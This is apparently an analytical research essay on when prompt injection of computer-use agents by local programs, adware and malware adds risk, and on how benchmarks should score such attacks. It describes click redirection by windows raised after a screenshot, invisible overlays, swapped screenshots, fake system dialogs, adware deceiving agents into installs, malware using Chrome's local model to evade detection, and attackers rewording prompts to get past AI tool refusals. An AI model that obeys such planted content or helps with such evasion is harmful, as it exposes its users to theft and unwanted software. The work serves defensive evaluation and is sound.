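A same-user program on a desktop computer has much less to gain from an agent that can use other apps than a sandboxed phone game does. If the program really can do whatever the user can, an injection adds risk only if one of the last two premises of the already-compromised argument is false. That would mean either that the agent can do something the user's account cannot, or that an attack can add risk without giving the attacker a new ability.

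### A perfect score on a Linux desktop

DesktopTOCTOU-Bench, which Xu published in April 2026, tests click redirection by a program of this kind. TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use", the usual term for attacks that change something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Xu assumes an attacker who can run any code in the user's desktop session without administrator rights, but can't alter the agent's software, its instructions or its connection to the model.

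Xu first measured how much time such an attacker has between the agent's screenshot and its click. While Claude Opus 4.6 worked through ten tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, this delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The attacks in the main experiments began one second after the screenshot.

A window that stayed hidden until then and rose over the agent's target caught all 45 clicks. A full-screen overlay caught 30 of 45. A fake system warning in the middle of the screen and a small banner in the corner each caught 0 of 45. The agent usually responded to the warning by reporting that it couldn't continue, which left the user's task unfinished. Xu lists the overlay and the banner as visible in the agent's screenshot, which doesn't fit the one-second delay, so some of these trials may have mixed redirection with ordinary on-screen injection.

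In a fifth attack, an invisible layer over a web page caught all 45 clicks and sent the page's form to the attacker's address. This attack requires control of the page, for example through a browser extension.

Xu then repeated the successful attacks on two other models.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen overlay | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Window raised after the screenshot | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
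| Invisible layer on a web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Xu had placed the window where Claude tends to click. Qwen3.6-plus aimed 5 to 20 pixels below the window's edge, so its 0% isn't evidence of better judgment. GPT-4o also tended to aim lower. An attacker who knew which model the agent used could move the window.

Xu's proposed defense takes another screenshot just before each click and compares it with the first. It cancels the click if the area around the target has changed, if more than 0.2% of the rest of the screen has changed, or if a new window has a suspicious title. The check takes less than a tenth of a second. With Claude, it stopped all 180 attacks that used a window, overlay, warning or banner, and it canceled no clicks in 30 trials without an attacker. It was almost useless against the invisible layer, which doesn't change any pixels. The 0.2% limit suits a quiet desktop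 like Xu's, but on a screen with a video or an animated advertisement, the check might cancel many legitimate clicks.

### What the redirected clicks were worth

In the hidden-window trials, the window that caught the click had a label such as "Confirm Transfer $9,999", but no money moved. The window belonged to the attacker's program, so the program only received a click event and gained no new rights. To steal money, the attacker would need a click outside that window, such as on the transfer button in the user's online bank, and the agent would add risk only if the program couldn't click that button itself.

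On X11, the older of the two main Linux display systems and the one in Xu's tests, a program can send input to the user's other programs. *X.org security* (Peres and Ravier, 2012) explains that this is possible because X11 trusts every program a user runs and isolates only one user from another. Programs usually send this input through an extension called XTEST. According to the *README.md* for libei, a newer Linux library for simulated input, XTEST has no useful way to distinguish simulated input or control it. X11 also has no counterpart to the Windows rule that keeps ordinary programs from clicking in administrator windows. A program could therefore type into an administrator's terminal itself, and would gain little more from an agent working there.

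Software can also simulate clicks that pass for a user's. Chrome requires a click from the user before a web page can trigger the first download of Google's small built-in language model. In *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) met this requirement with clicks from their own program on Linux and Windows.

The program in Xu's tests could therefore have clicked "Place Order" itself at any time. It already had all the agent's permissions within the desktop session ($S_A \subseteq S_P$), so a 100% success rate is compatible with no marginal gain. Xu didn't run a baseline without the agent, which would have shown this. The benchmark includes ten scenarios about privilege escalation, some with altered administrator password prompts, where a gain is more plausible. But the published results come from deleting a file, running a command and submitting web forms.

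Xu also assumes that the attacker can't touch the agent's software, which makes the program weaker than many programs running as the same user. The assumption makes sense if the agent's software runs outside the machine it controls. If the user has installed the agent under their own account on the same desktop, malware in that account can usually edit the agent's files, and an attacker who can do that doesn't need to fool the model.

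### Clicks on Wayland

Wayland, the newer display system, is much stricter. *The status of Wayland security* (Edge, 2014) reports that it doesn't let programs read one another's input or generate input that appears to come from the user. Simulated clicks must go through the compositor, the program that combines all the windows into one image and passes input to them. With libei, the compositor or a separate approval service can refuse a program's request to simulate input. The compositor can also show a warning while simulated input is active and discard such input while a password prompt is open. According to libei's *EI Protocol documentation*, the compositor can distinguish simulated clicks from those of a physical mouse, but the application that receives them can't. Programs can also simulate input at a lower level, through the Linux kernel, but this usually requires administrator rights.

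Programs written for X11 can run on Wayland, but the same controls may apply to them. OpenJDK's *RFR*, a proposed fix to Java's tool for simulating input, notes that clicks simulated through X11's XTEST extension now make the system ask the user for confirmation. These controls will affect more people as common Linux desktops drop X11. Ubuntu, for example, dropped the X11 version of its GNOME desktop in release 25.10.

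On Wayland, an agent whose clicks the user has approved holds a permission that a newly installed program lacks, so a malicious program could gain by fooling the agent. But an unsandboxed program may have other ways to get the same result. Edge points out that Wayland can't prevent a program from loading its code into another of the user's programs. In their *RFC*, developers of the GNOME desktop complain that outside applications call its internal interfaces to avoid the approval step. They proposed accepting calls only from listed programs, which would make the interfaces merely "less convenient" for unsandboxed applications.

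Some legitimate tools can control the desktop without XTEST. Debian's *gnome-ponytail-daemon*, a helper for automated software testing, controls the pointer and keyboard through GNOME's remote-desktop interface. Cua's *Linux and Wayland*, the documentation for a computer-use driver, describes activating on-screen controls through the accessibility interface without moving a pointer, though raw keystrokes still need approval. If malware can use the same interfaces, the agent's approval to click adds little to what the malware can already do. Whether it can use them depends on the compositor and its settings, so a tester would have to try this on the desktop in question.

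### When the attacker controls the agent's software

Liu and colleagues use the term "visual confused deputy" for an agent that acts on a mistaken view of the screen. The model selects one element to click, but the coordinates it gives are those of another. The model may have misjudged the position, someone may have altered the screenshot, or the screen may have changed before the click. Their demonstration, ScreenSwap, uses an altered screenshot.

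In Liu and colleagues' example, an agent helps security analysts on a shared server. Its dashboard has a routine button, "Acknowledge Alert", and a restricted one, "Admin: Reset Credentials". The attacker has used a malicious tool connected to the agent to take over its runtime, the software that sends screenshots to the model and carries out the model's clicks. The runtime swaps the images of the two buttons before the model sees them, so when the model tries to acknowledge an alert, it clicks the reset button. On a mock dashboard, the click opened the dialog for resetting credentials, which the researchers count as privilege escalation.

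But the attacker controlled the runtime before the model saw anything. Since the runtime carries out the clicks, the attacker could have used it to click the reset button without involving the model. Either way, the click works only if the dashboard accepts a reset from the agent's account. The attacker may well have gained new permissions by going from a malicious tool to control of the runtime, but swapping the buttons added none.

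Liu and colleagues' defense is still useful because it would also apply to clicks that a compromised runtime makes up. A separate program checks the image of each click's target and the model's stated reasoning, and blocks the click if either looks dangerous. On 260 screenshots of professional software, the best version caught 87.4% of simulated misdirected clicks and wrongly blocked 11.2% of correct ones. In a test with plain buttons such as "Send", the image check caught none of the dangerous clicks, while the reasoning check caught all of them. But the checker would need its own screenshot and a trustworthy copy of the reasoning, because a compromised runtime could falsify both.

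### Accounts and machines that only the agent can reach

The third premise is false if the agent can reach something that the user's account on the device can't. Suppose one agent operates both a user's laptop and their office computer, and malware on the laptop can't reach the office computer. The malware displays a notice that a contract on the office computer must be sent to a new address. Earlier screenshots remain in the agent's history, so the agent may act on the notice when it next works on the office computer. The attacker then gets a document that the malware couldn't reach, which amounts to a new permission for the purposes of this argument. The same is true of an online account that the agent has signed in to from its provider's servers instead of the user's browser.

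A skeptic can reply that malware rarely needs on-screen prompt injection, because the user's passwords and sign-in tokens are usually on the device. The Nx attack of August 2025, in which malware collected developers' credentials and tried to use their AI tools, is good evidence for this. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own report, that attackers stole the token the team used to publish its packages and released malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours.

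The stolen data included access tokens for GitHub, where developers store their code. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis of the leak by the security company Wiz, reports that the attackers used these tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. Almost 90% of the GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories containing the leaked secrets. An ordinary program on a developer's computer thus gave the attackers access to online accounts without having to fool an agent.

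The reply is convincing for any account whose tokens the malware can read, but it doesn't cover the office computer or a sign-in that exists only on the provider's servers. So whether the agent adds permissions depends largely on where its sign-ins are stored, which is easy to miss in a test on a single desktop.

### Counting risk without new permissions

The other possible gains make an attack easier, or harder to detect, without changing what the attacker has permission to do. The fourth premise excludes them because it counts only new abilities. But risk normally includes how likely a harm is. Let $L(h)$ be the loss from a harmful outcome $h$, and let $p_P(h)$ and $p_{P,A}(h)$ be the chances that the attacker causes it without and with the agent. If the losses simply add up, the agent changes the expected loss by:

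$$\Delta = \sum_h L(h)\,\bigl[p_{P,A}(h) - p_P(h)\bigr]$$

Suppose malware steals a user's tax records in 60% of attempts, with antivirus software stopping the rest, and in 80% of attempts with an agent's help. The theft was already in $R(P)$, what the program can do alone, so it isn't part of the marginal gain $G$. But the agent's help raises the expected loss per attempt by a fifth of the loss from a successful theft, so the fourth premise is false if "risk" has its ordinary sense of expected loss.

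A skeptic can respond that any useful software has this effect. A fast file-search tool also helps malware find tax records, but no one reports the tool as a vulnerability. Bug bounty programs therefore have good reason to keep rejecting such reports, since the agent's developer has no permission check to fix. A company deciding whether to install agents on thousands of computers has less reason to ignore the effect, because the size of the effect matters to that decision. There is still little evidence of how large it is.

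### Actions that look like the user's

An attacker may want an action to look like the user's own choice or an agent's mistake. Liu and colleagues argue that ScreenSwap would look like an ordinary misclick, citing a benchmark in which 56.7% of agents' actions missed their target. That explanation becomes less plausible as agents get more accurate. A redirected click is harder to explain from the agent's log, because the agent may mistakenly report that it pressed the right button.

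*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* examines a related problem, in which an attacker gets an agent to corrupt its own memory, instructions or settings. The operating system can record which process changed a file, but a harmful change can involve the same account, file and type of operation as a legitimate one. Broad detectors flagged a substantial part of the agents' normal activity, and more selective ones covered only some of the attacks. However, the attacker in this study had no direct access to the machine, so it could make the changes only through the agent.

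A program running under the user's account can make the same changes without the agent. The main difference is that the system's records would then show the malware's process instead of the agent's, so using the agent might mislead an investigator. A shop or bank would see the same device and signed-in account either way. Using the agent helps conceal the malware, but it also puts a fake dialog in the agent's screenshots. If the user or the developer keeps them, they are evidence that malware acting alone would not have left.

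### Getting past malware detection

Security products look for suspicious programs, so an attacker might prefer to use a trusted one. Fleshman and Lucas tested a version of this in November 2026 with Gemini Nano, the small language model built into Chrome. Their attacker already has an ordinary user's rights and writes a script that gives the model tasks. The model has no permissions of its own, so the script reads files and carries out any actions, while the model analyzes what the script gives it. The malware uses the model directly instead of deceiving an agent with a false message on the screen.

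The model runs on the computer, so the attacker doesn't need an account with an AI company, and no requests to such a company appear in the network traffic. Windows Defender flagged a larger version of the script that could take screenshots and move the mouse, because it resembled a known hacking toolkit, but didn't detect a smaller version. Fleshman and Lucas suggest that defenders look for Chrome running under a script with its own separate profile, although they haven't tested this on a working organization's logs. When they reported that a program could get around the click requirement, Google marked the report "Won't Fix", in line with Chrome's policy on local attackers.

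Malware has long hidden behind trusted programs such as PowerShell, the command tool that comes with Windows, so the skeptic can fairly call this an old technique with a new tool. The attacker gains some concealment and doesn't have to supply a model. An on-screen injection could provide similar concealment if the agent performed a step that would look suspicious coming from an unknown program. But the injection has to appear on screen, and the agent's developer may be scanning screenshots for injections.

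### Finding the valuable files

Malware that can read every file still has to identify which ones are worth stealing. In Fleshman and Lucas's tests, Gemini Nano flagged 93% of the files that contained passwords, keys or other credentials. Only 65% of the files it flagged really contained credentials when the harmless files were full of convincing decoys, compared with 90% when the harmless files were ordinary source code.

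The researchers also gave the model a complete simulated theft. It had to read a password from a photo of a sticky note, open an encrypted archive, find a private key among five files and copy the right one. With only a general goal, it succeeded in 60% of trials, often wasting its limited steps on repeated actions. With a numbered plan and a checklist, it succeeded in 82% (41 of 50). A small model that comes with a browser can therefore save an attacker some work, if the attacker does the planning.

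The Nx attack used a similar idea on real victims, about half of whom had at least one of the AI tools the malware looked for. Wiz found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the malware's requests, and that almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because it could search only certain folders by default. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The attackers kept rewriting their instructions, and one version, which presented the search as authorized security testing, led to refusals.

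The AI tools helped steal data in less than a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that leaked this way, compared with more than 2,000 in the whole leak. The malware's ordinary code, which took environment variables and tokens directly, caused most of the damage. *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, a study by Safety, another security company, also found that the malware's instructions to the AI tools often didn't work.

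The skeptic can also reply that even if the tools work, malware doesn't need the victim's AI. The first version of the Nx instructions mostly listed folders and file names to search for, which an ordinary search command could have handled. When the task does require judgment, malware can copy the files and have the attacker's own model sort them elsewhere. Using the victim's AI still saves the attacker effort, and it helps hide the theft if uploading everything would attract attention.

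The agents of late 2026 are far more capable than the tools on the Nx victims' computers, so they could save an attacker more effort than the low success rate in 2025 suggests. A stronger agent could probably find a valuable contract even if the file name didn't identify it, provided the agent didn't refuse. But the agent's skill would give no new permission to a program that runs as the same user and can already open that contract.

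## Adware and bundled installers

The adware in the photo-viewer example has the full rights of the user's account, so it could copy the user's documents at any time. Its maker doesn't program it to do so because the business depends on security products not blocking the adware. An agent with the same rights gives the adware no new ability, but the agent might do something profitable for the maker that the maker isn't willing to have the adware do itself.

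### Unwanted software and malware

Microsoft sorts the programs its security products look for by behavior. Malware compromises the user's security, for example by stealing personal information or locking the device for ransom. Unwanted software takes away the user's choice or control, for example by installing other programs without permission, bypassing a consent dialog or making alarming claims about the device's health. Potentially unwanted applications are a milder category that Microsoft doesn't consider malware. They include most adware, such as programs that insert advertisements into web pages, and bundling software, which offers to install other companies' programs.

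The same program with the same permissions can move from one category to another if its maker changes what it does. The penalties for moving into a worse category are mostly commercial. AppEsteem, a company that certifies consumer software, keeps a public list of deceptive apps. According to its *ACR Compliance Skill for AI Coding Tools, and the complete ACR reference*, security products may block or remove a listed app without asking the user, and payment processors and advertising networks may drop it. AppEsteem sells certification, so it has an interest in making these penalties sound serious, but other companies impose penalties too. Under its *Unwanted software* policy, Google can suspend advertisers' accounts after at least seven days' warning.

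AppEsteem's *Compliance Guardrails* (2026) describes an app that a customer had submitted for certification. The app turned off Microsoft's antivirus software, put malicious advertisements in every browser and scared users into paying for an upgrade. The customer withdrew it after AppEsteem threatened to list it, but had already been distributing it. The app turned off the antivirus software without any help from an agent.

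### How bundled installers get consent

A bundled installer offers extra programs alongside the one the user wants. The box for an extra program may already be ticked, the decline button may look disabled, or the wording may imply that the extra is required. One click may also accept several programs. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues) shows an installer whose "Express Install" option accepted eight offers. The paper says that deceptive companies use such prompts to "nominally satisfy user consent requirements".

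The study followed four large pay-per-install networks from January 2015 to January 2016. Software makers pay these networks for each new installation. The network wraps a popular program in a downloader that also offers the makers' software, and whoever distributes the popular program gets a commission. Makers of unwanted software paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation. The networks distributed about 160 families of software a week, and 59% of them were flagged as unwanted by at least one antivirus engine. Thomas and colleagues estimated that pay-per-install networks caused more than 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did.

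The software maker may not know how a distributor obtained the user's click, which makes it easier for each company to blame another. To avoid detection, the networks' downloaders checked for particular antivirus products before showing an offer, and some of the programs they installed were set to stay inactive for 20 days so that the user wouldn't immediately notice new advertisements.

These figures are for Windows a decade ago, and the business may have changed a lot since. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) attributed only 0.1% to 4% of unwanted installations on Android to pay-per-install.

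The rules have become stricter in some ways. AppEsteem's *updated deceptor requirements* (2017) banned grouping offers behind a single accept button. AppEsteem's *Stop Interrupting! New ACR-013 goes live in April 2023* (2022) announced a rule against interrupting an installation with unrelated offers, because users tend to think they must accept them. AppEsteem later relaxed another rule after the Chrome and Edge installers stopped asking users to agree to their terms and relied instead on a line on the download page. *Thanks to Edge and Chrome, our ACRs now allow landing-page-only, opt-out consent* explains that no antivirus maker would block those two browsers, so it would be unfair to hold smaller companies to the old standard. The relaxed rule doesn't cover offers of extra software or changes that weaken the user's security.

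### What the program can do and what its maker will do

Suppose the adware's maker earns a fee whenever someone installs a partner's browser. The adware could install the browser silently, but security companies would then have good reason to block the adware. Instead, it shows a window saying that the photo viewer needs the browser, and the agent clicks "Accept". The adware has only displayed an offer and responded to a click, so its maker can claim that the user agreed.

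Let $W(P)$ be the harmful outcomes that the maker is willing to have program $P$ cause directly, and $W(P,A)$ those that the maker is willing to bring about when agent $A$ is available. The maker can't choose an outcome that the program is unable to reach, so $W(P) \subseteq R(P)$. The agent's effect on what the maker will do is:

$$G_W = W(P,A) \setminus W(P)$$

The marginal gain $G$ can be empty while $G_W$ is not. In the photo-viewer example, the silent installation is in $R(P)$, so it can't be in $G$. But it isn't in $W(P)$, so it is in $G_W$ if the maker is willing to get the same browser installed through the agent. The expected loss also rises, because an outcome that the program could cause, but that its maker is unwilling to have it cause, has a probability near zero without the agent.

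An adware maker could earn more by showing the agent a misleading window than by installing silently. Suppose the maker receives $1 per installation, and being blocked costs it the equivalent of $3 per device. If silent installation has a 50% chance of being blocked, the maker expects to lose 50 cents per device ($1 in fees minus $1.50 in expected penalties). If the window persuades the agent 40% of the time and has a 5% chance of being blocked, the maker expects to gain 25 cents per device (40 cents in fees minus 15 cents in expected penalties).

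The claim of consent would only have to be convincing enough to keep the risk of being blocked low, but it looks weak by AppEsteem's standards. AppEsteem's rules let a program guide the user through a system's consent dialog, but the program "cannot answer on their behalf". AppEsteem also criticized an offer for the Opera browser in the installer of Recuva, a file-recovery tool, because the offer treated acceptance as permission to make Opera the default browser. AppEsteem held that only Opera could obtain informed consent for that change. If one program can't collect a person's consent for another, it would be odd to count a click as consent when a program obtained it by misleading the person's agent.

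### Agents facing deceptive designs

Researchers have tested agents on dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend. *SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents and 29 people on 313 tasks across 55 real websites to which the researchers had added dark patterns. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. The table shows how often each design worked, and its *DECEPTICON* figures come from the generated sites.

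| Test and design | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| SusBench, all designs | 32–38% | 33% |
| SusBench, option selected in advance | 63–87% | 56% |
| SusBench, confusing wording | 48–66% | 53% |
| SusBench, unwanted step presented as required | 8–17% | 8% |
| DECEPTICON, all designs | 60–79% | 31% |
| DECEPTICON, hidden or preselected extras | 50–86% | 55% |
| DECEPTICON, unwanted step presented as required | 46–72% | 34% |

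The two studies differ on whether agents do worse than people overall, but in both, agents and people often left preselected extras in place. In SusBench, the differences between agents and people were not statistically significant for any single design. The figures for agents were higher in DECEPTICON, perhaps partly because the researchers had an agent attempt each task and used the results to make the design harder to avoid. When they removed the deceptive elements from the generated sites, no agent took the unwanted action.

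The photo viewer's false message is most like an unwanted step presented as required. Agents resisted this tactic well in SusBench but poorly in DECEPTICON, so the existing results are a poor basis for predicting how agents would respond to the adware.

An agent can notice a manipulative design and still go along with it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, gave six agents one task for each of 16 designs. In one task, a box for sharing information was already ticked. All four agents built on general-purpose models left it ticked, even though two had mentioned it in their reasoning. OpenAI's Operator and Claude's computer-use agent stopped to ask the user. People working alone avoided this trap 33% of the time, compared with 80% for people who watched a recording of Operator and could object, but only about a dozen people faced it in each condition.

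Software installation has received less attention. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* includes 13 tasks with deceptive agreements, such as installation terms containing harmful clauses. Two open models, EvoCUA-8B and EvoCUA-32B, failed all 13, although one harmful result in three attempts counted as a failure. In an example from *RiOSWorld* (2025), a user asks for a free copy of Photoshop, and the agent installs a pirated version without checking it.

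None of these studies tests adware that is already installed and trying to profit from an agent. SusBench comes closest in one respect, because it used a browser extension to insert deceptive designs into websites, much as some adware inserts advertisements. Most participants thought the designs came from the websites. But Guo and colleagues used the extension to run the experiment, and didn't compare its effect through an agent with what it could have done alone, so the argument that agents make adware more harmful remains untested. Most of the agents in these studies ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and today's may respond differently.

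### Objections to the argument

Once agents are common, more unwanted programs may end up on users' computers, even if the adware could always have installed the browser itself and so gains no new ability from the agent.

The objection is stronger for software whose makers already act without the user. In *Forced Clicks from Wildfire’s Kudos Extension*, Edelman examined the code of a shopping extension that could open a store's affiliate page, which earns a referral commission, in a background tab and close it once it had loaded. Later versions had automatic activation on by default. A maker willing to do this has little need to persuade an agent. The argument for added risk applies to makers who will mislead an agent but won't program their software to do the same thing directly, and no one seems to have measured how common they are.

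Another objection is that misleading people already works, as the pay-per-install business showed, so adware's success against agents should be compared with its success against people. In SusBench, preselected options worked on agents 7 to 31 percentage points more often than on people, which is much less alarming than the agents' rate of 63% to 87% taken alone. An agent that asks the user about extra software could reduce unwanted installations. But an agent may respond to offers while the user is away, when no one would otherwise have clicked anything.

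Scanners might also treat text aimed at agents as a sign of malice. Instructions visible to an agent but not to a person would be hard to justify. Malwarebytes' *PUP Reconsideration Information* says the company may list a questionable program even if it doesn't neatly fit the published criteria. In the made-up calculation, the misleading window stops being profitable once the chance of being blocked exceeds about 13%.

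Wording that misleads both people and agents is harder to identify as aimed at agents. A window that falsely calls a browser "required" may break existing rules, but it doesn't show that the maker intended to mislead agents. Scanners may miss the wording if they examine only the installer file, because a downloader can fetch its offers from a server, as those in the study by Thomas and colleagues did. No scanning engine flagged the app in the action rebinding study, though the app's text was only part of that attack.

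### The photo viewer's adware

Suppose the user installed the photo viewer and its adware before handing control to the agent. The adware's maker wants the fee for installing the partner's browser, which would install more easily with a security setting turned off. The table assumes a cautious maker who avoids behavior that security companies would clearly treat as malicious.

| Outcome | Can the adware do it alone? | Would its maker have it do so? | Might its maker use the agent? | What the agent could add |
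|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading the user's documents | Yes | No | No, the theft would still look like malware | Nothing |
| Installing the partner's browser | Yes | Not without a click | Yes, by calling it required | A more likely installation |
| Turning off an ordinary security setting | Yes | No | Perhaps, by calling it a setup step | A more likely change |
| Turning off a setting that needs administrator rights | No | Not applicable | Perhaps, if the agent has those rights | A new ability |

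In the second and third rows, the adware gains no new ability, so the already-compromised argument holds on that point. But the user may still end up with an unwanted browser or weaker security that the maker wouldn't have risked imposing directly. A test would miss this difference if it ran the adware alone and recorded only what it *could* do. Recording what the adware does would also require having a person answer the same window for comparison, because that person might have clicked "Accept" too.

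If the maker is less cautious and would install the browser silently anyway, the agent adds no risk in the second row, even though the program, its permissions and the window are the same.

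## How evaluations should score these attacks

A click on "Accept" can give a sandboxed game a new ability, but it may add nothing to what malware with the user's full rights can already do. A score that combines these cases is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark's assumptions about the attacker and its criteria for success.

### What benchmarks let the attacker do

Some benchmarks exclude malicious programs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hijacking JARVIS*, present AgentHazard, a test of Android agents in which the attacker can publish content, such as a product description or a social media post, but can't alter any app or the phone's system. They argue that pop-ups usually require the attacker to have their own app, which would have difficulty passing a security review and would rarely be encountered by agents in normal use.

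Misleading content written by people diverted the seven agents in 28.8% of cases on average, compared with 9.8% for bare instructions such as "Click here!", though the models behind those agents are now old. The exclusion makes sense for a test of shops and social media, but the reasons for it are weaker than they look. No scanning engine flagged the notes app in the action rebinding study, although an app store's review may be stricter than a scanner. An agent that sets up a photo viewer for its user will also certainly encounter that app.

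*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) sets similar limits for desktop agents. The attacker can't change the user's request, the agent's instructions or the model, and can add text only where a website normally accepts it, such as in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file. The paper criticizes earlier tests for giving attackers full control of a web page or operating system, and it excludes pop-ups for the same reason. Its own tests favor the attacker in one respect, because the planted text always fits the user's request.

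In 50 of the benchmark's most dangerous cases, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 83% of valid trials and against Claude Opus 4.6 in 50%. Some of the benchmark's harmful outcomes, such as deleting a protected system folder, require administrator rights. The score therefore depends on both the agent's judgment and the rights the testers gave it.

Calling an attacker "unprivileged" can also be misleading. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) compares five ways to put content in front of a phone agent. It excludes windows drawn over other apps, which need a special permission, and notifications, which are too brief. It keeps ordinary text, such as emails and product reviews, and fake dialogs that an app shows inside its own window, which need no permission.

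In their scenario, the fake dialog comes from an altered copy of a real app, such as an unofficial version without advertisements. Someone who installs an altered messaging app will sign in to it, so the app can probably read and send their messages without an agent. Fooling the agent would give the app more access mainly when the agent can act in a different app. The word "unprivileged" accurately describes what the app needs to draw the dialog, but it leaves out what the app can already do.

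Evaluations shouldn't count the testing software's permissions as the attacker's, because that software only imitates what a seller or an app could have displayed. Both phone benchmarks insert their false content with a monitoring app, and Jin and colleagues also use full administrator access to the simulated phone.

### Pop-ups with no program behind them

Other benchmarks show the agent a pop-up without specifying what displayed it. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* has 50 such tasks out of 300. AI models write each pop-up from the agent's last three screenshots to fit its current task, and give the pop-up one button that accepts its claim and one that rejects it. An attack counts as successful if the agent clicks the accepting button in any of three runs. By this measure, the pop-ups worked on Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 94% of tasks and on Claude 4.5 Opus in 44%.

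To write such pop-ups, an attacker would need to see the user's screen, which a web page normally can't. The design therefore assumes the attacker starts with access that the benchmark doesn't specify. Clicking either button only closes the pop-up. The benchmark is stricter about what counts as unsafe in its other 250 tasks, where opening a phishing page is scored as safe unless the agent then does something harmful there, such as entering personal information.

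*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with pop-ups that exist only in the screenshot. The underlying application doesn't change, and the software records a failure if the agent clicks inside the fake dialog. This is a safe way to teach an agent to ignore pop-ups and takes few resources, but it can't show what an attacker would gain from the click.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *MMA-SafetyBench*, test forged system dialogs in much the same way. GPT-5 chose the attacker's target in 75% of 209 desktop cases. They say they don't check whether a click happens, anything on the computer changes or any harm follows.

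### Clicks, attempts and outcomes

Counting clicks can overstate an attack's harm, but it can also understate its influence, because an agent that tries to click the malicious button and misses can look cautious. In the desktop cases of Wang and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet hit the button 43% of the time. The figure rose to 79% when they also counted cases in which the agent accepted the false message but missed the button, or gave up on the user's task.

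An agent may also try to carry out an attack and fail. In the main tests by Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o attempted the harmful task in 92% of cases and completed it in 66%. More capable agents can complete more attacks without being more likely to attempt them, so a benchmark should report both attempts and completed attacks.

Sometimes the agent causes harm that the benchmark doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that had to delete one recipe and saw a false message that its task was infeasible. It opened the phone's settings and cleared all the recipe app's data, which deleted every recipe. A test that checked only whether the agent had given up would have missed the damage.

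Evaluations shouldn't count an agent as resisting an attack it never saw. When a security expert chose a fixed place for each attack, the three agents that Jin and colleagues tested never saw it in 12% to 23% of tasks. Choosing the place from each agent's earlier route reduced this to between 4% and 6%.

The attacker's effort matters even more. Only 7% of attacks based on fixed templates succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 85% succeeded when an automated attacker could revise its message over up to 15 attempts. In these tests, fake dialogs succeeded 89% to 96% of the time, and ordinary text 78% to 82%. This comparison favors dialogs, because a dialog attack counted as successful as soon as the agent tapped "Accept", while a text attack usually had to produce a result such as a sent message.

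### Four ways to count local programs

A benchmark can leave out attacks from local programs, count them like other attacks, report them separately, or count only those that give the attacker something the local program did not already provide.

Leaving out attacks from locally running software keeps the test focused on attackers who need only a website or an email address, and it matches Chrome's policy on local attackers. But it treats a sandboxed game the same as malware with the user's full rights. A phone benchmark with this rule would omit many of the cases where the agent adds the most risk, including action rebinding.

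A good argument for counting every attack equally is that an agent which obeys a false warning from malware will probably obey the same warning on a web page. The test has therefore found a weakness that someone else could use, even if the malware gained nothing.

This argument depends on whether the same image could reach the agent by another route. A web page can draw a Windows dialog inside its own tab, but it normally can't draw one over the taskbar or another program's window. Even the same wording may work differently on the desktop and on the web. In the 2024 pop-up study, the generic virus warning worked far better in the desktop test than in the web test, though the tests also differed in other ways. A tester who wants to count a redundant attack as evidence about web pages should test the same message on a web page.

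Reporting results separately for each level of rights the attacker starts with lets readers ignore the levels that don't concern them. But each level then needs enough cases to give a reliable result.

Counting only what an attacker gains beyond what the program could already do is the most direct answer to the argument that the machine is already compromised, but it hides the agent's behavior. A score of zero could mean that the agent refused every request, or that it obeyed every request from programs that didn't need its help. An agent that obeyed would be dangerous on a phone, where programs have fewer permissions. This method also misses adware whose maker would use an agent to install a browser but wouldn't install it silently.

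The most useful report would show, for each level of rights the program starts with, how often the attacker's outcome occurred and how often the program couldn't have produced it alone. The first number mostly describes the agent, while the second also depends on the device the agent runs on and the permissions its user has granted.

### Recording the rights on both sides

The tester should first write down what rights the attacker starts with and how the attacker got them. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system that automates test attacks on agents, sensibly requires the tester to set up a realistic compromise "rather than silently granting access" when a scenario relies on a compromised source.

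Evaluations need more than a broad description of the attacker. Xu lists both a malicious application and a browser extension as ways to get access to the user's desktop session. An extension usually has far fewer rights than an installed application, so the two belong in different groups.

An evaluation should describe the agent's rights in the same detail, including its account, any administrator rights, the apps it may use and the online accounts it is signed in to. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. For example, the same click on "Turn off" may change a security setting on one computer and do nothing on another.

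Sometimes these descriptions are enough to show that an attack adds risk, without further testing. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injected instructions, the attacker can add text to a document, message or tool result but can't directly use the agent's tools. The attacker can take unauthorized actions only through the agent, so a successful attack gives them an ability they didn't already have.

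### The no-agent baseline

When the attacker has a program on the device, the tester can run a no-agent baseline to measure what that program achieves by itself. The tester resets the machine and lets the program try for the same outcome without the agent, with the same starting rights and time limit. In the usual control, the agent does its task without an attack. Wang and colleagues ran that control and found that agents completed 84% of the tasks on average. This shows that the agents were competent, but it doesn't measure what the attacker gained.

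The baseline should be the most effective program the tester can build with the same permissions, including known ways around protections such as UAC. A program written only to display a false dialog would always fail without the agent, so every successful attack through the agent would look like added risk. If the stronger program succeeds on its own, the attacker didn't need the agent. If it fails, the tester may have missed a method, and an incomplete baseline makes the agent look more dangerous than it is. The published results should therefore describe what the tester tried.

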